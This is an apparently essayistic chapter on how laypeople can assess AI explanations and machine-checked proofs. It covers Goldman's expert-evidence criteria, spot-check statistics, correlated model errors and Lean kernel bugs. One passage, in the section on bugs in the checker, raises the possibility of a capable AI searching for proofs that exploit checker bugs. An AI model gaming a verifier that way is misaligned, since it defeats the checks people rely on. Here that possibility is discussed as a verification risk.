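If reading an explanation reveals little about whether it is right, a non-expert can look for evidence about its source instead. Suppose the house buyer gives the structural report to two AIs, and one answers that the movement "has stopped" and the other that it "may be continuing". According to Bell, Rico Hauswald calls this the "subject/2-AI" problem, and it closely resembles an older problem about people. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asked how a layperson can justifiably believe one expert over another without becoming an expert.

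Hardwig described a layperson's reliance on experts as blind. Goldman thought this was too pessimistic. A layperson who lacks an expert's reasons can still have good grounds for thinking that one expert's reasons are better than another's.

### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that a layperson might have about an expert. Each has a rough counterpart for AI.

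| Evidence | For a human expert | For an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | How well the expert answers a rival's points | How well the AI answers objections |
| Agreement | Other experts who reach the same conclusion | Other AIs, or the same AI asked again |
| Third-party appraisal | Degrees, licences, peer review | Benchmarks and outside evaluations |
| Interests and biases | Who pays the expert | Who built the AI, who supplies it and how they make money |
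| Track record | Past claims that turned out to be right | Past answers, and tests that people can run on demand |

Skill in argument loses most of its value as evidence of expertise when the source is an AI. Goldman accepted that laypeople can seldom judge an expert's argument directly, but he thought they may notice when one expert rebuts every point and the other leaves rebuttals unanswered. He took this as a sign, though not a conclusive one, that the first has greater expertise. He also suggested that quick, smooth replies might show that an expert knows the subject well, but warned that skilled debaters can give the same impression. An AI replies quickly and smoothly whether or not it is right, and it can produce some rebuttal to almost any objection, so the buyer will rarely see it leave one unanswered.

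Evidence about interests carries over better to AI. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A buyer can similarly ask whether an AI that the seller's agent provides is biased towards the seller. Goldman was more worried about biases that affect a whole field, because the experts who confirm a claim then share the same bias. This is a concern with AI too, since companies train their models on much of the same text and compete for many of the same users.

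### Claims that anyone can confirm later

Goldman thought track records might be a layperson's best evidence, but checking how often an expert has been right seems to require the same expertise. He answered that a claim only experts can assess at one time (an esoteric claim) can become one that anyone can assess at another (an exoteric claim). In 2001 only an astronomer could say whether there would be an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to look up and see. Similarly, a driver who could not have diagnosed a fault can tell whether the car starts after it is repaired.

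A few successes of this kind can be strong evidence when there are many possible answers. A doctor who picks a medicine that works from tens of thousands is unlikely to have guessed. Success on yes-or-no claims can be weaker evidence. If nine in ten houses with old cracks have stopped moving, a surveyor who calls every house stable will be right 90% of the time without any skill.

An AI that explains documents has one track record for reporting them accurately and another for whether the conclusions it passes on turn out to be true. Anyone who has the engineer's report can immediately check whether the AI describes page 41 correctly. It may take ten years to find out whether the foundations really have stopped moving, and the result will mostly reflect the engineer's work. The buyer can therefore test the AI's faithfulness to the report long before anyone can test the report's conclusion.

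People can also build up an AI's track record much faster than a surveyor's, by giving it a hundred old reports on houses whose later history they know and getting the results by the evening. But the AI may have learned the outcomes during training. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of AI forecasting, used 568 questions and repeated its analysis on 414 of them because answers to the others might have leaked into the training data. A report on a famous collapse would be a poor test for this reason, but a private report on an ordinary house is unlikely to have leaked.

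### Fields with no test for outsiders

Goldman's solution works only where non-experts can eventually check the claims. Nguyen objects in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* that in some fields they never can. He calls a field "obvious" if an average adult can judge its results, as in aeronautical engineering, where anyone can see that planes rarely crash. Other fields are "subtle", such as number theory, where an outsider cannot tell a good proof from mechanically generated nonsense.

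Non-experts can have reason to trust a field they cannot judge if another field, whose success they can see, relies on it. Most people cannot judge particle physics, for example, but they can see that nuclear reactors work, and nuclear engineers rely on particle physics. Nguyen calls a field a "cognitive island" if non-experts can neither judge it directly nor check it through such a link. He thinks the most likely examples are morality and aesthetics, and that philosophy, literary theory and macroeconomics may also qualify. Complete novices cannot identify the experts in such a field. People with some knowledge can, but those with poor judgement will tend to choose poor advisers, who then reinforce their mistakes. A buyer who tries several AIs and keeps the one whose answers seem most sensible runs the same risk.

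Few technical fields are islands in this strict sense. Most of engineering and medicine has visible successes and failures, and much of theoretical science has links to them. Even number theory is less isolated than Nguyen's example suggests, because encryption depends on it and software can now check some proofs. Elijah Millgram, whom Nguyen discusses, is more pessimistic. He argues that every academic discipline is at least subtle, since a university dean who wants to hire a chemist has to ask the chemists. But a dean who struggles to rank chemists can still have excellent evidence that chemistry works.

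More often, a field has a good test but the particular question lacks one. Safe planes are evidence that aeronautical engineering as a whole is reliable, but very weak evidence that an AI has correctly explained one stress calculation. Tests are also slow or noisy for many important questions, such as whether a dam will survive a once-in-500-years flood or whether a drug causes harm after 20 years. Nguyen uses the term "cognitive swamp" for a field that outsiders can check only with great difficulty, and suggests high-end finance before the mortgage crash as an example. House foundations are a small-scale example, because the test takes years and most houses pass it regardless of what the engineer wrote.

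### Spot checks

A buyer who cannot wait ten years can still check a sample of what the AI wrote. Suppose the AI's explanation makes 200 claims about the report. The buyer picks ten at random, compares each with the report and finds no errors.

If the AI's error rate is *e*, the chance that *n* random checks all come out clean is (1 − *e*)^*n*. The usual 95% upper limit is the error rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

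*e* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Random checks, no errors found | 95% upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

For more than about 30 checks, dividing 3 by the number of checks gives nearly the same answer. The limit is not an estimate of the error rate. An excellent AI would probably pass ten checks out of ten, but an AI that gets a quarter of its claims wrong would also do so about one time in 18. After ten clean checks, a buyer who initially thought every error rate equally likely would expect about one claim in 12 to be wrong.

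Small samples are therefore more useful for exposing a terrible source than for confirming a good one. If the AI is wrong half the time, ten checks will almost certainly reveal it. Showing that the error rate is below 1% takes about 300 checks with no errors, which could be as much work for the buyer as reading the report. Even one error in 30 checks raises the upper limit on the error rate from 10% to 15%.

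### Why the checkable items are not a random sample

This arithmetic assumes that every claim was equally likely to be checked. In practice, people check the claims they can. The buyer can confirm the number of gauges, the dates of the readings and the sentence on page 41, but not the AI's added claim that nine months of readings is normal for a house on clay, because the report does not mention it.

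Suppose the buyer can check 60% of the AI's claims, and 30 random checks among those reveal no errors. The limit of about 10% applies only to that 60%. Nothing in the sample rules out errors in all of the rest, so the limit for the whole explanation is

0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.46.

The buyer can only assume that an AI is about as accurate on claims they cannot check as on those they can, and there are reasons to doubt this. An AI can often copy the facts that a layperson can confirm straight from the page, while the other claims call for judgement. Developers also find it easier to train and test AI on tasks whose answers they can mark.

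*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) shows how far performance can differ between tasks. Fifteen models answered 1,042 questions, reviewed by legal experts, from memory. The best model scored 0.905 out of 1 on multiple-choice questions, which anyone with an answer key can mark. On questions requiring written answers, no model scored above 0.45 for factual correctness. The two scores measure different things, so they can't be compared directly as error rates. But someone who had seen only the multiple-choice results would have been far too confident in the written answers.

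The multiple-choice questions were still useful for choosing between models, because models that did better on them nearly always did better on written answers too (a rank correlation of 0.94). So a buyer may be able to tell from an easy test which AI is better, but not whether either is good enough. Judging models by whether their answers addressed the question would have been misleading, because those that scored higher on this tended to score lower for correctness.

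Some difficult claims have parts that anyone can check. About half of the legal rules the models cited were correct, and the rest were either the wrong rules or made up. A non-expert can look up whether a rule exists, and a made-up one is good evidence against the whole answer. Even if all the rules are real, they may still be the wrong ones.

### What a second AI adds

Asking a second AI is easier than checking, and the buyer can do it even for claims they cannot check. Its agreement is weaker evidence if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first.

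Suppose an AI affirms 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones, and the buyer starts out thinking a claim is as likely to be true as false. When the AI affirms it, the probability that it is true rises to

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 0.82.

Now a second AI of the same quality affirms the claim too. If its errors are independent, it is no more likely to accept a false claim because the first AI did, and the probability rises to 0.95. But suppose it affirms 95% of the truths and 60% of the errors that the first one affirmed. In that case,

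(0.5 × 0.9 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.6) ≈ 0.88.

| The second AI | Truths it also affirms | Errors it also affirms | Probability if both affirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errs independently | 90% | 20% | 0.95 |
| Shares many errors | 95% | 60% | 0.88 |
| Copies the first | 100% | 100% | 0.82 |

Goldman proved a general version of the last row, using the example of a guru with devoted followers. A second source's agreement is evidence that the first is right only if the second is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong. If it agrees 40% of the time in both cases, its agreement adds nothing, so occasional disagreement does not show that a source is independent.

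If the second AI rejects the claim, the probability that the claim is correct falls from 0.82 to 0.36. With these numbers, the fall is the same whether or not the AIs share errors. But an independent AI would reject 80% of the errors that the first one affirmed, while an AI that shares many of its errors would reject only 40%. The buyer should therefore take a similar AI's objection seriously, but be only weakly reassured if it doesn't object.

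In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (2026), the mathematician Najib Idrissi describes doing roughly this. He gives a promising argument to two or three other models, asks them what is wrong with it, and then reads it critically himself. He does not count the models' agreement as independent confirmation, because their errors are not independent. The house buyer cannot assess the argument personally, but can take any objections the models raise to the engineer.

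According to Goldman, a second opinion can be at least partly independent if the second expert has separate evidence, or examines the first expert's reasons critically enough to have rejected them if they were bad. Two AIs that read the same 60 pages have no separate evidence about the house, so their agreement can support a claim about the report's contents but adds nothing to the engineer's evidence about the foundations.

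### How often different models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another set, with more options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Manrique and colleagues found that on Colombian law, models that were wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time.

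The 60% measured by Kim, Garg and colleagues is not the same as the 60% in the example above. Theirs counts only questions that both models got wrong, while the example needs the share of all the first AI's errors that the second one repeats. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, come closer to this by having pairs of models judge the same fixed claims. If two models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share of false claims that both accept is

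*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

With both rates at 20%, a 60% overlap corresponds to a correlation of 0.5. Gorbett and colleagues measured an average correlation of about 0.25 in the answers of 15 openly available models. At that level, the second AI would repeat 40% of the first AI's errors, and its agreement would raise the buyer's confidence to 0.91 instead of 0.88. The example therefore somewhat overstates the overlap for an average pair of those models, though some pairs overlap much more.

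Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine models from seven developers. The models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula from survey research converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

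9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2.

At that correlation, adding more models could never raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. People also disagree about many of these sentences, so some of the "errors" are debatable. But on the items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes. Unanimity was still informative, since the panel's accuracy fell to 63.1% when any model dissented.

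Human experts are not fully independent either, because they read the same textbooks and learn from the same teachers. Kohli estimated that panels of ordinary people were worth four to six votes, about twice as many as the AI panel. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

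Choosing AIs from different companies gives only limited protection against shared errors. In Kohli's study, the average error correlation was about 0.44 for pairs from the same company and 0.39 for pairs from different companies, and the most similar pair was Claude and Gemini, which have different makers. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that models from the same company share more errors, but so do more accurate models, even when different companies built them. The models in all these studies are older than today's best. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but the link between accuracy and shared errors is a reason to expect that their remaining mistakes will still overlap.

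In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and all 67 failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%). The correlations between pairs of models would have predicted only about 2.3%, so comparing models two at a time understates how often they all fail together. But the models may not all have given the same wrong answer, and where their answers differed, a reader who asked several of them would at least have had a warning.

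A majority vote is therefore no substitute for a good model. On the Colombian multiple-choice questions, a vote of all 15 models scored 0.843, below the best model's 0.905. Kohli's best model also matched or beat the full panel on every task. But a buyer who doesn't know which model is best, and would otherwise pick one at random, gains a little from the vote. In Kohli's main test, the nine models were right 67.5% of the time on average, and the panel was right 72.0% of the time.

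### Asking the same AI again

A non-expert with only one AI can ask it the same question in a fresh conversation. Language models choose their words partly at random, so an answer that changes from one conversation to the next was probably close to a guess. An answer that stays the same may be right, or the AI may be repeating a mistake.

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers to hard science and mathematics questions, with 50 attempts by the same model at each question. Models were more often right when their answers were consistent, but the relationship was weak. GPT-4.1, the largest model in the main study, gave the same answer in at least 80% of its attempts on 77% of the science questions. That answer was wrong on 48% of those questions, while its most common answer was wrong on 52% of all the science questions. The buyer would therefore have learned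 almost nothing from its consistency.

Consistency was more informative for a smaller model, GPT-4.1 mini, when it reasoned step by step. Its most common answer was right 58% of the time overall and 72% of the time when its answers were highly consistent. These models date from 2025, and the questions were hard for them, so the error rates are a poor guide to current systems. But consistent answers can still be wrong. If an AI drops the nine-month limit because it habitually shortens caveats, it will probably drop it in every conversation, so having it check the claim against page 41 is still the better test.

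The buyer can also ask about a claim and its opposite. Gorbett and colleagues use the statements that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. An AI that accepts both must be wrong about one, and a person can see this without knowing any arithmetic. The buyer could ask in one conversation whether "the report concludes that the movement has stopped" is true, and in another whether "the report does not conclude that the movement has stopped" is true.

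This check misses an AI that confidently accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, because its answers are consistent. When Gorbett and colleagues gave two models such pairs of claims, up to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false. The check exposed between 30% and 78% of these shared errors as contradictions, depending on the test, and the rest looked the same as agreement on the truth. The models that contradict themselves least may also be the most pleasant to use, so a model that passes this check still needs further checking.

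### Benchmarks and outside evaluators

Few people will run hundreds of checks themselves, so most will rely on somebody else's. A benchmark, a standard set of questions with known answers, is the closest thing an AI has to a professional exam. Outside evaluators who run benchmarks have less reason than the developer to overstate the model's abilities, though they may depend on developers for access or money.

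Goldman treated credentials as a form of agreement, because examiners pass candidates who accept what the examiners take to be the basic facts of the field. This also applies to AI, since another AI often marks its answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that an AI marker gives inflated scores to models less accurate than itself, because it marks an answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake. It also marks down models better than itself. A high score from an AI marker may therefore just reflect agreement between two AIs. To guard against this, Manrique and colleagues had human experts mark answers without knowing which model had written them. The experts ranked the models in nearly the same order as the AI marker did.

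Even simple marking software can make large errors. Chen's first program for extracting answers misread the responses of models that wrote at length. Correcting it changed one model's measured accuracy on the same answers by 26 percentage points.

A buyer who finds a published score should ask what task the AI was tested on. A test in which models summarise scanned engineering reports and engineers mark the results would be very good evidence. A high score on multiple-choice engineering questions is weaker evidence, because those questions don't test whether a summary keeps the limits stated on page 41 of a report. The score should also be for the version the buyer is using. Idrissi points out that a system may behave differently after an update, on a new subject, or when a new way of working gives it different problems. He argues that independent checks should continue even after a system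 has proved more reliable than people, because otherwise nobody would know whether it still was.

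## Replacing expert reading with a machine check

Spot checks and benchmarks cover only a sample of what an AI produces, but a computer can check every step of a mathematical proof. This gives excellent evidence for the conclusion, even to someone who cannot follow the proof. Mathematicians need such checks nearly as much as laypeople do. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, because no researcher can personally verify every result.

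### What a reader still has to trust

To use a proof assistant such as Lean, an author writes both the statement of a theorem and its proof in a formal language, in which each step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A small program called the kernel checks the proof and rejects it if any step fails. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or whether anyone understands it. A reader who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can therefore skip the proof. They still have to trust the kernel and the computer it runs on, and to know that the formal statement means what they think it means.

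A machine check helps most when a proof is too long to read. In 1998 the mathematician Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. The proof had about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of computation. After years of work, the journal's referees were reportedly "99% certain" of it but could not check all the computations (Fukui, 2026, *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*). Hales then led a project to write a formal version, which took about 20 work-years (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

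Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, measured how much less there is to read when a proof is formal. For ten results that OpenAI released with Lean code in August 2026, the proofs took up 20.6 megabytes and the statements 55.6 kilobytes, a 379-fold difference. But the statements also contained 218 definitions of their own, though they could have relied more on Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematical library. Someone who knows the field and can read Lean has to compare each of these definitions with the usual meaning of the term, so the remaining reading takes as much expertise as before.

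The intermediate results do not need as much scrutiny as the theorem's statement. As Mickus and Petkevičius explain in *ProofVMM* (2026), once the kernel has accepted the whole proof, a bizarre or trivial step inside it cannot make a correctly stated theorem false.

### Four questions about "checked in Lean"

In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Xena Project's blog, Kevin Buzzard set out four questions to ask before believing that claim about AI-written code:

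1. Does the formal statement match the theorem as people understand it?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Does the proof exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

Buzzard illustrates the first with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. His Lean version covers all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, and looks right at first glance. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the formal statement is false, though Lean still accepts it as properly written.

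People would soon notice that slip, because nobody could prove the statement. A slip that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately wrote one for Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 6 − 20 comes out as 0. Karazoupis used this rule to word the conjecture so that 3 and 3 count as the two primes for every even number from 6 upwards. All six kernel checks correctly accepted the proof, because the misworded statement is true.

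Other mismatches are less contrived. Mickus and Petkevičius audited a campaign to find faster ways of multiplying whole numbers. Five of its ten sub-projects were labeled "Proved", but two of those covered only special cases with fixed numbers. Even Hales's unusually careful project had a subtle mismatch. Kallel and El Louadi report that a constant in its result could vary from one packing of spheres to another, although the intended theorem needs the same constant for all of them.

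A non-expert can ask whether the statement comes from Mathlib, where experts have vetted the definitions. If it doesn't, they can ask who has checked it, and possibly nobody has. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions outside Mathlib. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest of those definitions.

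A non-expert can also give an AI the formal statement alone, ask what it literally means, and try small cases such as 0 and 20. How reliable this check is depends on the AI. Mickus and Petkevičius cite a test in which, when Gemini 3.8 Flash judged that a theorem had been formalised, it was wrong 17.9% of the time because the formal statement was weaker than the original. GPT-6 Sol made no such mistakes but recognised only 52.4% of the theorems that had been formalised, so its approval was much better evidence than its rejection.

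Answering the second question takes computing power as much as mathematics. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13 million lines of code on Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory. He told the company that he could make no claims about the work until he had seen it compile, so Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Few non-experts can compile the code themselves, but they can look for reports from people outside the company who have.

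Lean code can compile without fully proving its theorem, because an author can use the keyword "sorry" in place of a missing proof or add an axiom that assumes the hard part. A tool called comparator checks that the code proves exactly the statement in a short separate file, using only permitted axioms. Mathlib's proofs rest on three standard axioms, so a non-expert can ask for comparator's result and the list of axioms, and be suspicious of any others. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts unreviewed AI proofs in the same category as malicious ones and recommends comparator for both.

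### Bugs in the checker

The fourth question became practical on 25 July 2026, when Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about repeatedly halving or tripling whole numbers. He had produced it with AI help, and Lean accepted it. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explained in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the kernel had skipped a check on one complicated kind of definition. He called this a mistake in the program, not a flaw in Lean's logic. Another user reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction, from which any statement follows, and the developers posted a fix an hour after he reported it.

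The disproof had also passed a week-old version of nanoda, a separately written checker. That version had an unrelated bug, which its developers had already fixed, and the false proof exploited both bugs. Agreement between independent checkers is good evidence when their errors coincide only by chance, but it is weaker when a capable AI searches for a proof that fools both. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit such bugs unless someone asked it to. A non-expert should still ask which checkers accepted a proof and whether the versions were current.

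Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, responded to the bugs by supervising Claude as it wrote a new checker, con-leche, and a proof that the checker's method cannot accept a false theorem. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), relying on con-leche still requires trusting that ordinary set theory is consistent, which the proof assumes, and that Lean's official kernel checked the proof correctly. It also requires trusting the compiler, the software that translates con-leche into machine instructions. To reduce the risk from compiler faults, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, with a proof that the translation follows the same method. A fault in Lean's compiler is unlikely to exist in Rust's as well, so a proof that passes both versions is fairly safe from compiler errors.

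### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics papers by an internal AI model, reporting progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of them within 24 hours, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). About 45% of the papers came with Lean code. Buzzard notes that none of the three withdrawn papers did, and attributes the withdrawals to a sign error.

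The papers with code are probably safer, as the withdrawals suggest. But of 290 results with Lean code, Buzzard found around 38 in which the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. A reader who assumed that Lean had checked the main result whenever a paper came with code would have been wrong about one time in eight.

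That failure rate covers only the first question. In mid-November, Buzzard wrote that nobody had yet systematically run the tests for many of the papers, though he had no reason to expect failures. Anyone with the skills and a large enough computer could run them. A non-expert who reads about one of these results can ask whether anyone has run the tests for it.

OpenAI's smaller release in August had already led to a dispute over what its code meant. One of the ten results was a counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, which concerns certain infinite groups. A critic argued that the groups OpenAI had constructed lacked a required property, and a mathematician at the company disagreed. Kallel and El Louadi found the dispute unresolved four weeks later, with some participants asking language models who was right. The formal statement is only 223 lines long, but no specialist had publicly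 explained what it means. The company's records list the project as "agent-reviewed".

Kallel and El Louadi seem too pessimistic in thinking that reading the formal statement would not be enough to settle this dispute. By their own account, the statement includes the disputed property with its standard definition. If the rest of the 223 lines are right, the kernel has already checked that the groups have this property.

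### The Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function encodes the prime numbers. The Riemann hypothesis is that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, every point where this function equals zero lies on one line in the complex plane. If the hypothesis is true, it gives the best possible bound on how far the number of primes up to a given size can be from its expected value, as Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*. Levent Alpöge released his proof on 20 November 2026 as 175,187 files of Lean code with a four-page note. According to Fukui, Alpöge explained in the note that he had not yet mastered the large body of mathematics around the argument and thought it wrong to post an enormous unreadable document.

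The community could answer Buzzard's first question immediately, because Mathlib already contained the hypothesis. In ordinary notation, its one-line statement is:

if ζ(*s*) = 0, *s* is not −2, −4, −6, …, and *s* ≠ 1, then the real part of *s* is 1/2.

The condition *s* ≠ 1 shows what vetting involves. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib's version has a value there that nobody chose. An early statement of the hypothesis left the condition out. If that value had been zero, the statement would have been false for a reason unrelated to primes. Fukui recounts that two mathematicians showed that the value is about −0.98, and that the current statement excludes the point anyway. He says the people who did this work were in effect refereeing the proof years before it existed.

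The remaining questions took about a day to answer. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, kept a public log, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026). All the files had compiled without errors by 16:43 UTC on the day of release, and the theorem depended only on the three standard axioms. By 22:05, the full proof had been accepted by nanoda in 28 minutes and by con-leche in just over three. Older copies of Breitner's two checkers had given no verdict because they did not support one kind of definition in the proof. Lean's own kernel was still checking the exported proof.

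By the next afternoon, dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities reported that two independent tools had matched the proved theorem to Mathlib's statement, and that Lean's official kernel, both of Breitner's checkers and several others had accepted the proof. These checks used an export with no executable code, so nothing hidden in Alpöge's files could have tampered with them.

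Claude helped find the proof and wrote con-leche, and Sutherland ran his checks with Anthropic's coding tool. Claude's involvement would be a serious concern if those had been the only checks, but nanoda is a separate program by Chris Bailey, and other people repeated the work on their own machines without needing Sutherland's log. Sutherland also published the commands. The quickest check needs about 50 gigabytes of memory and took under four minutes on his machine, so a determined non-expert could rent a computer and run it, but would need others to interpret the output.

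In a manuscript dated the same day, J. L. Nielsen objected that the code relied on trivially true definitions. This objection prompted an independent audit, *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026). If the definitions belong only to the proof and the final statement is Mathlib's own, they cannot make the theorem false. A non-expert who knows this can see, without reading any Lean, that the objection doesn't show the theorem to be false.

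Also on 20 November, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of a more general form of the hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that within about eight hours several people had used AI models to find problems in the draft. Experts could read Masullo's proof, and another mathematician had been doing so for months. A non-expert still had far better evidence for the proof checked in Lean, even though nobody could read it.

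### The dispute over unreadable proofs

De Toffoli and Duede think that a proof has to be intelligible and shareable to justify mathematical belief. They concede that the proofs mathematicians write are often incomplete, with unstated assumptions and small mistakes. They say the standard explanation of why such proofs still justify belief is that someone could in principle turn them into formal ones. If that explanation is right, it is hard to see how an actual formal proof could be a worse reason for believing a theorem than an informal one, even if it is a much worse way of learning mathematics.

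Their objection describes a real change for mathematicians, who used to be able to check a proof without taking anyone's word for it. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician, makes a similar complaint in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), where he says he believes results that Lean has verified but regards this as basically an appeal to authority. Non-experts have always had to take someone's word for a proof. After a machine check, they still rely on people's reports, but the reports are about a procedure that others can repeat, which makes them easier to confirm than an expert's private judgement.

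In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) reject machine-generated proofs more thoroughly. In 1979, with Alan Perlis, they argued that a theorem becomes credible through a social process in which people read, criticise and reuse its proof. They now object to OpenAI's October release on grounds of specification, regress and utility.

**Specification.** A formal proof is only as good as its definitions, and good definitions can take a century to find. In 1750, Euler stated that a solid's number of corners minus its edges plus its faces equals 2. The answer is 0 for a solid shaped like a picture frame, but the concepts needed to exclude such shapes did not yet exist. Buzzard concedes in his first question that a proof depends on its definitions. Kallel and El Louadi add that no software can remove the problem, because a program could compare a formal statement only with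 another formal statement, and someone would then have to judge whether that one was right.

This is a good reason to have experts read statements, but DeMillo and Lipton go further. They predict that for truly interesting theorems, formal provers "will always report *FAILED*". The Riemann hypothesis is clearly interesting, yet every checker that returned a verdict accepted the proof. Their argument is stronger for new or obscure questions, for which nobody has agreed on a formal statement in advance.

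DeMillo and Lipton argue that checking a proof by machine only moves the trust elsewhere, to the AI, the kernel, the compiler and the operating system. This is true of all but the AI, since the kernel would reject a false step from any source. DeMillo and Lipton cite the summer's bugs as proof of the danger and blame "shared architectural blind spots" for nanoda's failure, although de Moura describes two unrelated mistakes.

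They also cite a post on Terence Tao's blog as evidence against Lean and attribute it to Tao, but Hales wrote it. He was explaining why mathematicians can have confidence in formal proof, which he values for its reliability "in support of science and civilization". He points out that results can be translated between ordinary set theory and the kind of logic Lean uses. Bresolin and Mamino (2026) explain more precisely, in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, that Lean's logic is consistent if and only if standard set theory is consistent together with an additional assumption about very large infinite sets. A contradiction in Lean's logic itself would therefore be an upheaval for mathematics generally.

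DeMillo and Lipton are right that some trust is always needed. Their most serious worry is that one undetected falsehood in a shared library could make anything provable. Rechecking with an external checker helps, because it covers the library results that a proof uses as well as the new ones. A team of referees reading a written version of Alpöge's proof would also make mistakes, because it would run to many thousands of pages.

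DeMillo and Lipton ask what use an unreadable proof would be even if the statement and the software were perfect, since it tells readers only whether it was verified. They want AI companies to present one important result at a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, with a representative who can explain it and answer questions from the audience. No one could have fully done this for the Riemann proof in November.

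How useful a machine check is depends on what someone wants from a theorem. Mathematicians have proved many results of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then…". If a machine check confirmed a proof of the hypothesis, anyone using these results could drop the "if", even without understanding the proof. A yes-or-no result can be very useful to someone who needs only the conclusion. It is much less useful to a researcher who wants to apply the proof's method to another problem, and Fukui calls this shortfall an "understanding debt".

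People have started to make AI proofs easier to understand. In *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, Letovsky (2026) suggests that how easily people can understand a proof depends partly on its length when it can use a shared library of ideas, and that an AI's proof may have a clearer equivalent. Five days after Alpöge's release, others produced a compact edition of about 113,000 lines, roughly 150 times shorter than the original. It is still far too long for most people to read, but it shows that most of the original's length was unnecessary.

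### A checked proof and an unchecked explanation

A non-expert who asks an AI what the Riemann proof says will get an explanation in ordinary prose that no proof checker has verified. The AI might say that the proof allows hackers to break encryption by factoring large numbers. This does not follow from the theorem, but every checker would still accept the proof's 17 million lines, because the error is only in the explanation.

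In the house buyer's case, even a perfect check of the engineer's report would help little. The probability that every step went right, from the report to the buyer's understanding, was 0.73. A machine that guaranteed the report was correct would raise that only to about 0.77, because the AI could still misreport it and the buyer could still misunderstand the answer.

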